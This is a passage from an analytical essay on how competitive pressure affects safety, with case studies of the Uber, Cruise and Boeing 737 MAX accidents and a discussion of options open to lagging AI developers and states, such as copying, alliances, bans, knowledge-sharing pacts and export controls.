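Most of what outsiders know about why xAI or Meta loosened their safeguards comes from former employees and leaks. Fatal transport accidents are better documented, because investigators can demand documents and question engineers. Crashes involving Uber, Cruise and Boeing led to detailed inquiries, and each company was competing against a strong rival at the time.

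Being behind is only one possible cause of their mistakes. A company may also hurry to meet a deadline set by investors or owners, or manage its engineers badly. The inquiries clearly established what the companies did but were less helpful in explaining why. Only the congressional investigation of Boeing examined competitive pressure closely.

### What Uber's software saw

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own driving software. The U.S. National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

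The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time it changed her classification, it discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't determine that she was steadily crossing the road.

| Seconds before impact | Car's speed (mph) | Classification | Prediction or action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Standing still |
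| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Standing still, or travelling along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Standing still, then travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane; car plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; software holds back braking for one second |
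| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Alarm sounds and car starts to slow gently |

Uber had not programmed the software to expect people to cross the road outside a crosswalk, although its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times and the company trained its operators to watch for jaywalkers.

Uber's engineers had added the one-second delay because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. After the delay, the car would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision altogether. If it was too late for that, the car sounded an alarm and slowed gradually. Braking at once at the software's maximum force would have cut the impact speed from 39 mph to about 18 mph, though this estimate ignores the time the brakes take to build up force and a separate limit on how abruptly the software could apply them.

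The Volvo also had its own collision warning and emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Both companies told investigators that the two systems were incompatible, because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. With its emergency braking on, the car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

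Uber therefore relied on the human operator, who was streaming a television show on her phone and spent nearly a third of the trip looking down. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react. It found that the probable cause was the operator's inattention, but it also blamed Uber's "inadequate safety culture". The self-driving unit had no dedicated safety manager, and supervisors rarely checked the videos of operators, although the company had caught 18 operators using phones in the previous year.

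Until autumn 2017, each Uber test car carried two people, one to watch the road and one to record problems on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to one person. It told the NTSB that a new tablet had made recording easier and that the change allowed it to run more test cars.

### Uber's reasons for hurrying

Uber was far behind Waymo, the driverless-car company that grew out of Google. Uber's cars were struggling to meet a goal of 13 miles between human interventions, according to Business Insider, while Waymo's averaged nearly 5,600 miles, according to Cheddar's *Uber's Autonomous Crisis Has Deep Roots*. The companies tested on different roads and did not count interventions in exactly the same way, but those differences are unlikely to explain a gap of more than 400 to one.

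Travis Kalanick, then Uber's chief executive, called self-driving cars "existential" for the company and resented trailing Waymo, according to ABS-CBN's *Uber vs Google*. In February 2016 the engineer Anthony Levandowski texted him that "second place is first looser", Quartz reports. Levandowski added that they should "take all the shortcuts we can find". Waymo's lawyers later used that message in a trade-secrets trial, according to CBS News.

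The texts are weaker evidence about the crash than they appear, because Uber fired Levandowski in May 2017 and Kalanick lost his job in June, months before the company dropped the second operator. The shortcuts mentioned in the texts may also have meant acquiring technology faster, since the two men were discussing a start-up that Uber later bought.

Business Insider interviewed seven current and former Uber employees and read internal emails. It reported that leaders of Uber's self-driving unit feared the new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, would cancel their expensive project, and planned to impress him with a demonstration ride in about April 2018. In November 2017 a product manager asked engineers to limit the car to one "bad experience" per ride for a big public demonstration. Two days later, engineers announced by email that they were turning off the car's ability to brake or swerve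 hard in an emergency.

The engineers said they disabled the brakes for safety. They thought sudden manoeuvres could startle other drivers and that the operator would already have reacted to a real threat. Some employees suspected that the wish for a smoother ride also mattered. This is plausible because the two emails were close together, but it is unproven because neither mentions the demonstration as a reason for disabling the brakes.

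Uber's financial pressures are hard to separate from its lag behind competitors. Morris (2018) reported in *At Uber, Troubling Signs Were Rampant Long Before a Fatal Self-Driving Crash* that Uber was losing a lot of money, planned to go public and wanted to launch a driverless service in Arizona by December 2018. Some employees also received bonuses for reaching milestones quickly. If Uber's project had been leading, it would still have cost hundreds of millions of dollars a year, but its managers would have had less reason to fear cancellation.

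Dropping the second operator fits the claim about laggards best, because the unit could collect more test miles without hiring more people, and some employees objected on safety grounds. Uber had a technical reason for switching off Volvo's braking system. But by the time it resumed testing nine months after the crash, its engineers had moved their radars to another frequency and worked with Volvo to settle which system controlled the brakes. They could have done this before the crash if they had been willing to wait.

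Bad management explains other failures just as well. An engineer told Business Insider that teams at Uber didn't know which features other teams had disabled. Sherman (2018) reports in *Uber Reportedly Warned of Self-Driving Car Crashes Before April Fatality* that Robbie Miller, a manager at Uber, emailed senior colleagues about frequent accidents before Herzberg's death. A leading company could ignore such an email too, but Uber had a strong reason not to stop its cars.

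### Cruise's race to expand

By 2023 Waymo's main challenger was Cruise, which General Motors (GM) owned. Cruise had less experience than Waymo, which had run driverless taxis in Phoenix since 2020, but it started a driverless service in San Francisco in 2021, about a year before Waymo did. For a time the two companies operated there side by side, with Waymo expanding cautiously and Cruise planning to reach many cities quickly, according to *How GM's Cruise robotaxi bet derailed, turned into industry cautionary tale* (Parker, Guerrero and Melendez, 2025).

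Kyle Vogt, Cruise's chief executive, wanted to establish the company nationwide before Waymo did the same, according to people in management meetings cited in *GM admits to ‘numerous’ failings in Cruise robotaxi debacle* (Welch, 2024). He had other reasons to hurry. GM lost about $2 billion on Cruise in 2022, and Vogt had promised GM $1 billion in revenue by 2025, according to Understanding AI's *Kyle Vogt exits Cruise, leaving Waymo as the clear robotaxi leader*. Former employees quoted in Off the Kuff's *Another look at Cruise* said he also believed faster expansion would save more lives.

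Cruise's next president, Craig Glidden, told the New York Times that the company had been "really moving fast and other competitors were not", in an interview that appeared in The Star's *The very slow restart of GM's Cruise driverless car business* (2024). If he was right, Cruise saw a chance to overtake a careful leader rather than copying a reckless one, and its motive was closer to ambition than to the desperation of a company that expects to lose.

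On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her at 18.6 mph, stopped, and then drove on for about 20 feet with her trapped underneath. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise (2024) published an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. To avoid the pedestrian, the car would have had to start braking 0.78 seconds before impact, about when she landed in its lane, but it braked only a quarter of a second before. Exponent thought a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too, but would have stopped to find out what happened.

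The car moved on because its software wrongly registered an impact to its side, and it was programmed to pull out of traffic after a side collision. It was already in the outermost lane, but its map misplaced the edge of that lane. While the car dragged the woman at up to 7.7 mph, one of its cameras captured her feet and lower legs. It stopped because one wheel was turning differently from the others, which the software treated as a fault.

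These mistakes could have happened at a company that was not hurrying, and Exponent's analysis does not identify a skipped test or an overruled engineer. But a faster rollout exposes more people to such mistakes. Cruise later recalled all 950 of its vehicles to correct how the software responded after a collision.

The company's behaviour after the crash is better documented. By the next morning, more than 100 employees knew that the car had dragged the pedestrian. Staff showed officials a video without mentioning the dragging, and a poor internet connection probably prevented some officials from seeing the dragging for themselves. Executives wanted to expand in San Francisco at the time, and they were preoccupied with news reports that wrongly blamed Cruise for the first collision. One wrote that the company was "under siege".

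The law firm Quinn Emanuel found that Cruise's first two written reports to federal safety regulators omitted the dragging, and that senior lawyers had left a paralegal mainly responsible for preparing the reports. It blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but did not find that employees had intended to mislead them. The U.S. Department of Justice later charged Cruise with giving the federal safety regulators a false record intended to influence their investigation, and Cruise agreed to pay a $500,000 fine to resolve the charge.

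Quinn Emanuel also did not examine whether Cruise's cars or safety procedures were adequate, so no public inquiry tested whether rivalry with Waymo made Cruise expand too soon. The case is good evidence that Cruise was badly managed, but the evidence that competition motivated the company still comes mainly from people who spoke to reporters.

### Boeing's answer to the A320neo

In December 2010 Boeing's rival Airbus announced the A320neo, a version of its most popular airliner with new engines that would use about 15% less fuel. Boeing had been considering a new aircraft to replace its 737, which first flew in 1967. In July 2011 American Airlines, which had long bought only from Boeing, ordered 260 Airbus jets. That summer Boeing decided to put new engines on the 737 instead, because it could deliver this aircraft, the 737 MAX, years earlier than a new design.

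The new engines were larger, so Boeing mounted them further forward and higher on the wing, where they tended to push the nose up in some manoeuvres. To counter this, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that automatically tilted the horizontal part of the tail to push the nose down.

Engineers first designed MCAS for unusual high-speed manoeuvres. It activated only when both the angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) and the g-force were high, and it could move the tail surface by at most 0.6 degrees. In 2016 Boeing extended it to lower speeds, removed the g-force condition and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. MCAS could also activate repeatedly. It now relied on one angle-of-attack sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two.

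On October 29, 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the sea off Indonesia, killing 189 people. Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee found in 2019 that a miscalibrated replacement sensor had read 21 degrees too high. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down, and the captain countered it more than 20 times before handing control to the first officer, who could not keep the aircraft level. The committee blamed MCAS's reliance on one sensor, Boeing's assumptions about how pilots would react, information missing from the manuals, and mistakes by the airline's mechanics and crew.

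On March 10, 2019, another faulty sensor reading triggered MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX, and the resulting crash killed 157 people. By then pilots knew about the system, and Boeing had told them how to switch off the motor that moved the tail surface. The crew switched it off, but the aircraft was flying too fast for them to move the surface by hand. They turned the motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. American investigators agreed that MCAS played a central part but thought the Ethiopian inquiry paid too little attention to the crew's actions.

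### What Boeing told pilots

Before the Lion Air crash, most 737 MAX pilots did not know that MCAS existed. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure investigated why in *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Boeing wanted pilots of older 737s to be able to fly the MAX after a short computer course, without simulator training. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if regulators required simulator training.

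According to minutes of a 2013 Boeing meeting, describing MCAS as a new function could lead to more certification work and training. Employees decided to present MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing system. In 2016 Boeing's chief technical pilot asked the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the agency agreed. Officials who decided on training did not know that Boeing had extended MCAS to low speeds.

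Boeing admitted in a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. A jury later acquitted the chief technical pilot of fraud, so the admission is stronger evidence of concealment than of any one person's guilt.

Boeing also had warnings about the design. In a simulator in 2012, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation and judged the result catastrophic. The company's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond within about four seconds. In 2015 an engineer asked whether a single faulty sensor could make MCAS act wrongly. Another engineer later complained that managers had rejected a system for cross-checking airspeed readings because of its cost and possible effect on training.

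The House committee concluded that "tremendous financial pressure" to compete with the A320neo led Boeing to cut costs and protect its schedule. In an internal Boeing survey in 2016, 39% of the employees who did certification work on the FAA's behalf reported undue pressure. The evidence of competitive pressure is much better for Boeing than for Uber or Cruise, because the committee traced it through contracts, minutes and emails.

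Being behind Airbus best explains why Boeing built the MAX instead of a new aircraft. Boeing had been considering a new aircraft, which would have been safer but slower to develop, until Airbus began winning its customers. The decision was not reckless in itself, since Airbus had also put new engines on an old design. But the 737 was older and sat lower to the ground, which made larger engines harder to fit.

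Boeing's wish to avoid simulator training had more to do with money than with lagging behind Airbus. Airlines save on training whether they buy from the leader or the laggard, and Airbus also promoted the A320neo as easy for existing A320 pilots to fly. Boeing had the money to be more careful, since it spent more than $40 billion buying back its own shares between 2013 and early 2019. Lagging made it more urgent for Boeing to offer airlines savings on training, but a leader could have been tempted to do the same.

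Weak engineering management best explains why MCAS relied on a single sensor. Boeing had already built a version for a military tanker that compared two sensors. The MAX also had two, and Boeing's eventual fix made the software compare them, so hardware costs cannot explain the original choice. Engineers had underestimated the danger of a false activation, and nobody properly reassessed the system when it became more powerful.

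### Waymo's record as the leader

Waymo, the leader, gave machines more control than Uber did, and did so earlier. In November 2017, soon after Uber went from two operators to one, Waymo announced that it was testing cars in Arizona with nobody in the driver's seat. Removing the operator was probably less dangerous at Waymo than removing the second operator was at Uber, because Waymo had been testing since 2009 and its software needed far less human help.

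Over more than 100 million driverless miles, Waymo reported roughly 80% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities. Because this compares Waymo with human drivers, it doesn't show that Waymo was safer than Cruise. Cruise had driven about five million miles when its car dragged the pedestrian, the first pedestrian injury involving one of its cars. One such injury in five million miles is consistent with a true rate anywhere between about one per million miles and one per 200 million.

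Waymo has had safety problems despite leading in driverless cars. In May 2025 it recalled the software in more than 1,200 cars after some had run into gates, chains and similar barriers. That October, federal safety regulators opened an investigation after one of its cars drove around a school bus that had stopped with its lights flashing. In December, Waymo issued a software recall over how its cars behaved around school buses.

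These failures show that a leader can also put cars into situations they handle badly, and in the school-bus case the federal investigation came before the recall. But they do not show that Waymo cut corners. A recall can be a sign of caution, and a company that drives many more miles will discover more faults. No inquiry has published Waymo's internal emails, so outsiders know much less about its motives than about Boeing's. If investigators had examined Waymo's files as thoroughly as Congress examined Boeing's, the contrast with the laggards might be smaller.

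### Laggards that slowed down

Uber and Cruise both became more cautious after their crashes, even though they were then further behind than before. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car, kept to a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh and drove no faster than 25 mph. It also created a separate safety department, monitored operators' attention in real time and let any employee ask for testing to stop. Its rivals had kept testing during its pause. Documents seen by Business Insider show that at a meeting in September 2018, Uber's leaders were still calling for a public demonstration by 2019.

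Cruise's new executives told the New York Times that they were in no rush to return to the road. The Star notes that this risked letting Waymo get much further ahead. Both companies took less risk at this point, which suggests that lagging is not enough to make a company reckless.

After the crashes, California suspended Cruise's driverless permit and Arizona stopped Uber's tests. Another serious accident might have ended either project, so the companies' leaders had a reason to put survival ahead of catching up, like the managers in March and Shapira's theory, who become careful when close to ruin.

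Neither Uber nor Cruise became competitive again after growing more cautious. Uber sold its self-driving unit in 2020, and GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024. By then both had lost public trust as well as time, so their failure is weak evidence of what would have happened if they had slowed down before anyone was hurt.

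## Safer options open to a laggard

Uber and Cruise slowed down after their crashes, so a laggard can sometimes choose caution. Other options might improve its position without the danger of riskier automation, but the argument's fourth premise is that none of them does as well.

In the worked example, a laggard one unit behind has a 2.3% chance of winning with the safe method and 15.9% with the risky one. If it could halve the gap by copying the leader, the safe method would also give it a 15.9% chance, and it would no longer be true that the laggard must take more risk to improve its chances.

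However, the laggard could copy the leader and still use the risky method. If copying left it half a unit behind, the risky method would raise its chance of winning to 30.9%, and it should accept a disaster risk of up to 11.5%, slightly below the 11.7% limit before it copied anything. A safer option therefore removes the temptation to take the risk only if it brings the laggard nearly level with the leader, makes losing less harmful to it or takes it out of the contest.

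### Copying or buying from the leader

Copying is often the cheapest option in AI. A developer can build on an open-weight model or train its own model on a better model's answers, a method called distillation. In January 2025 DeepSeek reported that a mid-sized model trained on answers from its much larger R1 solved 72.6% of the problems in a mathematics competition. A model of the same size that the company trained by trial and error solved 47%.

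Leading companies say that rivals do this without permission. In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. If the accusation is right, these companies found a way to catch up without relying on risky experiments. But a model that learns mathematics or programming from the answers of a leader's model does not automatically learn to refuse the same requests, so copying can narrow the gap in ability faster than the gap in safeguards.

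Armed forces can copy too. Reuters reported in November 2024 that Chinese researchers, some of them at a military academy, had built an intelligence tool on an early version of Meta's Llama. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but the company had no practical way to enforce the ban because anyone could download the model.

Buying from a leader is quicker than developing a weapon at home, though it may bring more automation, as the American-made Hornet drone did for Ukraine. The buyer also depends on the seller, who can cut off supplies or updates.

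Copying and buying work best for a laggard that wants to keep up. They are less useful to one that has to overtake the leader, because the leader can withhold its newest work. They also fail where performance depends on local data, as with drone software that needs fresh images of the enemy's vehicles.

### Building more forces

A nuclear state that doubts its second strike can build more missiles instead of preparing to fire them sooner. Suppose again that an attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each missile independently. With the 20 or so long-range missiles that China had in the early 2000s, the chance that at least one survived would be 64%. With 320 missiles, one for each new silo China has built, at least one would almost certainly survive, and the average number of survivors would be 16. An attacker that aimed two warheads at each silo would need 640 warheads, more than a third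 of the number the United States has deployed.

China has nonetheless moved towards launch on warning while expanding its force. One reason may be that silos cannot move, and civilian researchers found the new ones in commercial satellite images in 2021. The calculation is also too optimistic if one improvement in the attacker's weapons would make every silo easier to destroy. Submarines and mobile launchers are harder to find than silos, so they give leaders a better reason to wait.

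Building forces takes time and money, which many laggards lack. The U.S. Navy expects its 12 new missile submarines to cost more than $100 billion. Automation has an even greater advantage on the battlefield. Ukraine, for example, cannot quickly raise another army, but it can fit guidance modules to thousands of drones. A rival may also respond by expanding its own forces, leaving the laggard poorer and no safer.

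### Relying on an ally or dropping out

South Korea has relied on American protection instead of building nuclear weapons. It began a secret weapons programme in the early 1970s, after President Richard Nixon withdrew about 20,000 American troops. Under American pressure, it joined the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1975 and gave up the programme. In 2023, with North Korea's arsenal growing, South Korea reaffirmed its commitment to the treaty and gained a larger role in planning with the United States.

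An ally can give a laggard less reason to take risks by making defeat less harmful. In the worked example, if an ally's protection raised the value of losing from 0 to 0.5, the highest disaster risk worth taking for a laggard one unit behind would fall from 11.7% to 4.3%.

An ally's protection fails if the weaker state doubts the ally, as South Korea did in the 1970s. It can also move the danger to the ally. In the 1950s, West Germany relied on the United States, which relied on nuclear weapons that some of its commanders could use without asking the president.

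A laggard loses least by dropping out when it can still prosper without leading. The Chinese company 01.AI, which the investor Kai-Fu Lee founded in 2023, stopped training its largest models in 2025 and began selling services based on DeepSeek's. Since it was no longer competing to build the best model, it had little reason to skip safety tests. Sweden also worked on nuclear weapons after the Second World War but gave up in the 1960s, because it had other uses for the money and could expect some American help in a war.

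Ukraine's experience makes this option look worse for a state with a hostile neighbour. In 1994 it agreed to give up the Soviet warheads on its territory in return for security assurances from Russia, the United States and Britain. Russia invaded in 2014 and again in 2022. Ukraine never had full control of those warheads, so keeping them might not have protected it. But other governments may conclude that giving up a dangerous capability is also risky.

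### Asking for a ban

A weaker state may also propose that all states give up a weapon. In 2013, when American drones were striking its border regions, Pakistan became the first country to call for a ban on autonomous weapons. A ban would suit Pakistan because India has more money to spend on them. India, the stronger rival, voted against a United Nations resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023, as one would expect.

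A lagging state can easily call for a ban on weapons that attack without a human operator, while preparing in case the ban fails. Pakistan, for example, has called for a ban, and its air force set up a centre for AI in 2020. A ban protects a laggard only if its rivals obey it, which is hard to check. An inspector who finds an operator's link on a drone cannot tell whether a software update would let the drone attack without it.

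The wider voting record does not divide neatly between leaders and laggards. Computer Weekly lists Russia and India among the five opponents of the 2023 resolution, and China, Israel and North Korea among those that abstained. In 2024, only Russia and North Korea opposed a broader resolution on military AI in committee, according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*.

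The United States supported that resolution but voted against a similar one in 2025. Klare (2025) reports in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* that it objected to "creating a global governance regime". A separate resolution that year asked nuclear states to ensure that humans keep ultimate control of their weapons. It passed the committee by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6* lists the eight opponents, which included six of the nine nuclear-armed states.

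In February 2026 Spain hosted a summit on the responsible use of military AI. Its declaration drew on an expert report that proposed barring AI from ever authorising a nuclear strike. Only 35 of the 85 participating countries signed the declaration, Hiebert reports. More than 60, including the United States, had signed the previous summit's document in 2024. China signed neither document, although it endorsed the first declaration in 2023.

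The table shows how five countries responded. The UN columns refer to committee votes.

| Country | Autonomous weapons, 2023 | Military AI, 2024 | Military AI, 2025 | AI in nuclear command, 2025 | Summit declaration, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | For | For | Against | Against | Did not sign |
| China | Abstained | Not opposed | Not opposed | Not opposed | Did not sign |
| Russia | Against | Against | Against | Against | Did not sign |
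| Israel | Abstained | Not opposed | Against | Against | Did not sign |
| North Korea | Abstained | Against | Against | Against | — |

The United States led in AI throughout this period, so its changed vote can be explained by a new president but not by its position in the race. Russia and North Korea are well behind in AI and resisted at least as firmly. Most of the countries in favour have no advanced autonomous weapons to give up, so their votes are weak evidence of what a laggard would sacrifice.

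Support for some kind of limit on autonomous weapons remains broad. In December 2024 the full General Assembly adopted a resolution on them by 166 votes to 3, according to Human Rights Watch (2024). In October 2026, 163 states supported another, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. Neither resolution is binding.

In November 2026 the 128 members of the UN convention on certain conventional weapons could have started negotiating a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. 98 states supported or were open to this (JURIST, *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons*, 2026). The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law was enough. The convention works by consensus, so any one country can block a decision (Associated Press, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more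 talks*, 2026). The members settled on two more years of drafting and postponed the choice between a binding and a non-binding text.

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping's November 2024 agreement on human control of nuclear weapons shows that a leader and a laggard can sometimes agree on a limit. Neither had to change much, because the American government had already promised in 2022 to keep a human "in the loop" for the actions most critical to a nuclear launch, as *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* notes, and China had kept launch authority with its top leaders. The agreement does not provide for inspections, and it allows AI in early warning, which might shape a human decision. The American vote in 2025 does not by itself mean that the United States has abandoned human control, since a government can follow a rule while refusing to let the UN supervise it.

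### Trading knowledge for restraint

A leader that cannot get a general ban might offer the laggard something in return for holding back. Stafford and Trager (2022) model such a pact in *The IAEA Solution*. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear power and checks that they are not building weapons.

In the model, two states accumulate knowledge about AI. Each period of research lowers a state's payoff by 1, may lead to a discovery and may cause an accident that harms both states. Each discovery beyond the leader's current knowledge has a small chance of being "transformative AI", a breakthrough that ends the race. The winner then receives a benefit in every later period, and the loser suffers a loss. Ordinary discoveries also have value, which a state receives in full if it alone has the discovery and splits equally if both do.

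Under the pact, the laggard stops its research. Whenever the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap stays the same. The leader keeps the final breakthrough. If either side breaks the pact, both race from then on. The leader is certain to win, the laggard gains knowledge without doing research, and both suffer fewer accidents because only one of them is experimenting.

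Stafford and Trager give an example in which the leader makes a discovery in 40% of periods and each discovery has a 10% chance of being the breakthrough, so the pact would last 25 periods on average. An ordinary discovery is worth 0.9 per period, winning is worth 1 and losing is worth −4.

| Laggard's distance behind | Does the laggard accept? | Does the leader keep sharing? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
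| 1 discovery | No | Yes | Race |
| 2 discoveries | Yes | Yes | Pact |
| 3 or more | Yes | No | Race |

A pact in which the leader hands over discoveries and the laggard gives up the race works only if the gap between them is neither too small nor too large. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect. A laggard one discovery behind has too good a chance of overtaking the leader to give up. Each discovery handed over lowers the leader's payoff by 0.45 per period, while winning instead of losing raises it by 5, so the leader will accept the pact if it removes a serious risk of defeat. When the laggard is three discoveries behind, the leader would almost certainly win anyway and has too little reason to share.

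Higher stakes can make this deal easier to reach, because the leader will share only if it fears defeat enough. If the loss from defeat is 1 instead of 4, the laggard would accept the deal at any distance, but the leader would refuse it at any distance.

The effect depends on ordinary discoveries being fairly valuable. If they are worth little, a laggard that is far enough behind stops racing, with or without a deal. If they are worth too much, no deal is possible however far behind the laggard is, because the leader wants to keep its discoveries and the laggard wants to make its own.

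Paying the laggard to stop may not work. The leader would pull further ahead each year, until the laggard could no longer threaten to rejoin the race and the leader had no reason to keep paying. A laggard that foresaw this would resume racing before it fell too far behind, and a leader that expected this would stop paying even earlier, so the deal could collapse at the start. The leader can avoid this problem by sharing knowledge with the laggard, which keeps it close enough to threaten to rejoin. In other cases, though, only cash payments work.

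Stafford and Trager also allow for cheating, and they test two kinds of secrecy separately. In one version the laggard can do research in secret, and in another the leader can hide its discoveries. A pact can survive either kind under some conditions, for example if the breakthrough is a long way off or an accident would do great harm.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty is a historical case. By the end of 1966 the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed that no more countries should get nuclear weapons. Countries without them, including several that American intelligence had judged able to build a bomb within a decade, objected to a permanent division between nuclear and non-nuclear states. From 1967 the superpowers added promises of civilian nuclear technology, and the UN General Assembly approved the treaty in June 1968. About 40 countries could now build nuclear weapons, and nine have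 them.

The treaty's effect is hard to isolate because many members also had a nuclear-armed ally. Some studies that Stafford and Trager cite found that countries receiving civilian nuclear help were more likely to seek weapons, although one of them also found that joining the treaty made countries less likely to do so. North Korea joined in 1985, used a supposedly civilian reactor to make plutonium and announced its withdrawal in 2003.

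A similar deal over AI would be harder to check, because a country can hide software more easily than a reactor. The model also assumes that knowledge from the leader carries no risk of accident for the laggard, which is doubtful for weapons. An army with poorly trained operators could misuse a guidance system that its supplier had tested thoroughly. A government that believes defeat would end its regime is also unlikely to promise its rival the final victory.

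### Do export controls make a laggard desperate?

Unlike a knowledge-sharing pact, export controls limit a laggard's access to technology. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. By putting China further behind, the controls could discourage it from adopting riskier automation. They could instead encourage it to take that risk by convincing Chinese leaders that they will lose if they wait.

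The worked example partly supports both sides. If the controls push a laggard from one unit behind to two, the highest disaster risk it should accept falls from 11.7% to 2.2%. But pushing it from half a unit behind to one hardly changes that limit. For a laggard that considers disaster no worse than losing, going from one unit behind to two raises the limit from 85.7% to 99.9%.

A laggard that expects the gap to widen also has a reason to act while it still has a chance. Japan was in this position in 1941, when the United States, which supplied most of its oil, cut off exports. Japan had reserves for perhaps two years. Its naval chief, Osami Nagano, compared the country to a patient who would slowly decline without a dangerous operation, and in December Japan attacked the United States. The embargo made waiting look much worse, although it was a response to Japanese expansion and the two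 countries had other disputes.

Chip controls are less threatening than an oil embargo, and Chinese companies have found safer responses. DeepSeek reported that the final training run of its V3 model cost about $5.6 million and used 2,048 chips that Nvidia had weakened to comply with American rules. Other developers have rented computers abroad or copied the leaders' models. No public evidence shows that the restrictions led China to loosen human control of its weapons. The restrictions may still have reduced safety, since a company short of chips has fewer to spare for testing.

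Export controls also do little to stop cheap military automation. The Russian drone that hit Zaporizhzhia carried a cheap Nvidia computer, although Western governments had restricted such exports to Russia for years. A country without the chips to train a leading AI model can still build a drone that nobody can stop.

Whether a wider gap makes everyone safer depends on whose mistakes cause the harm. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager find that a race is more dangerous when the loser has more influence on overall safety relative to the winner. The case for controls is therefore stronger for the most advanced AI, where a distant laggard may be unable to build the dangerous system, than for weapons that a weak country can already make.

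Stafford and Trager count refraining from export controls as a way of sharing technology, so the United States could also offer to relax some controls in return for limits on dangerous uses of AI. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, but in return he asked for 25% of the revenue rather than restraint by the Chinese government.

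### Sharing locks and safety advice

A leader may be more willing to share a safety device than a weapon or a chip. In December 1962, six months after President Kennedy ordered coded locks for nuclear weapons in NATO, the Pentagon's top lawyer, John McNaughton, described the locks in a public speech so that the Soviet Union might adopt something similar. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) treats such cooperation as a precedent for AI, since the United States may again find it in its interest for its competitors to be safer.

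Later offers went less smoothly. In *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, Hecker (2026) recalls that China had come late to nuclear science and was eager to learn from the Americans, who were equally keen to work with it. Yet when China asked about coded locks in the 1990s, the Clinton administration refused to answer because doing so might have revealed too much about American warheads. Exchanges between the two countries' weapons laboratories ended later that decade amid accusations of Chinese spying.

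The two governments opened a nuclear security centre near Beijing in 2016, but their rivalry has since "derailed official engagement", according to NTI, a non-profit that works to reduce nuclear dangers. Experts from both countries still met there in July 2026.

The New York Times reported in 2007 that the United States had spent almost $100 million helping Pakistan protect its nuclear arsenal, including on helicopters, night-vision goggles and training. The United States did not share its coded locks. American lawyers thought sharing them might violate the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and Pakistani officials feared the locks would contain a hidden switch that let the United States disable their weapons. A laggard that worries about its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack has an especially strong reason to refuse such locks.

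AI makes it harder to separate safety from performance. Software that helps a drone recognise civilians also helps it recognise soldiers. RAND therefore suggests that it may be safer to avoid technical cooperation with China and instead discuss procedures for managing risk or reporting incidents. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* proposes an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems, modelled on the one that American and Soviet navies used to avoid collisions at sea. Rivals could then exchange information about accidents without giving each other better weapons.

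Even help that only improves safety could encourage a laggard to deploy more automated systems, an effect known as risk compensation. Suppose an army flies 100 drones without supervision and 4% of them, or four drones, attack the wrong target. If better software cuts the rate to 1% but leads the army to fly 1,000 drones, ten will attack the wrong target. The software reduces the number of mistakes only if the army flies fewer than 400.

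The coded locks on NATO's nuclear weapons may have had a similar effect. Kennedy had paused sending nuclear weapons to allies, but plans for the locks ended the pause, and the American stockpile in Europe kept growing. Military planners wanted more weapons anyway, so the locks may only have removed an obstacle to sending them.

The leader could reduce this danger by attaching a condition to its help, as in Stafford and Trager's pact. For drones, the condition could be that each carries a link through which an operator can stop it. Investigators could partly check this from wreckage, as Ukrainians did when they found no antenna on the drone in Zaporizhzhia. An army facing heavy jamming would be the least willing to agree, because its drones would often lose the link and have to turn back.
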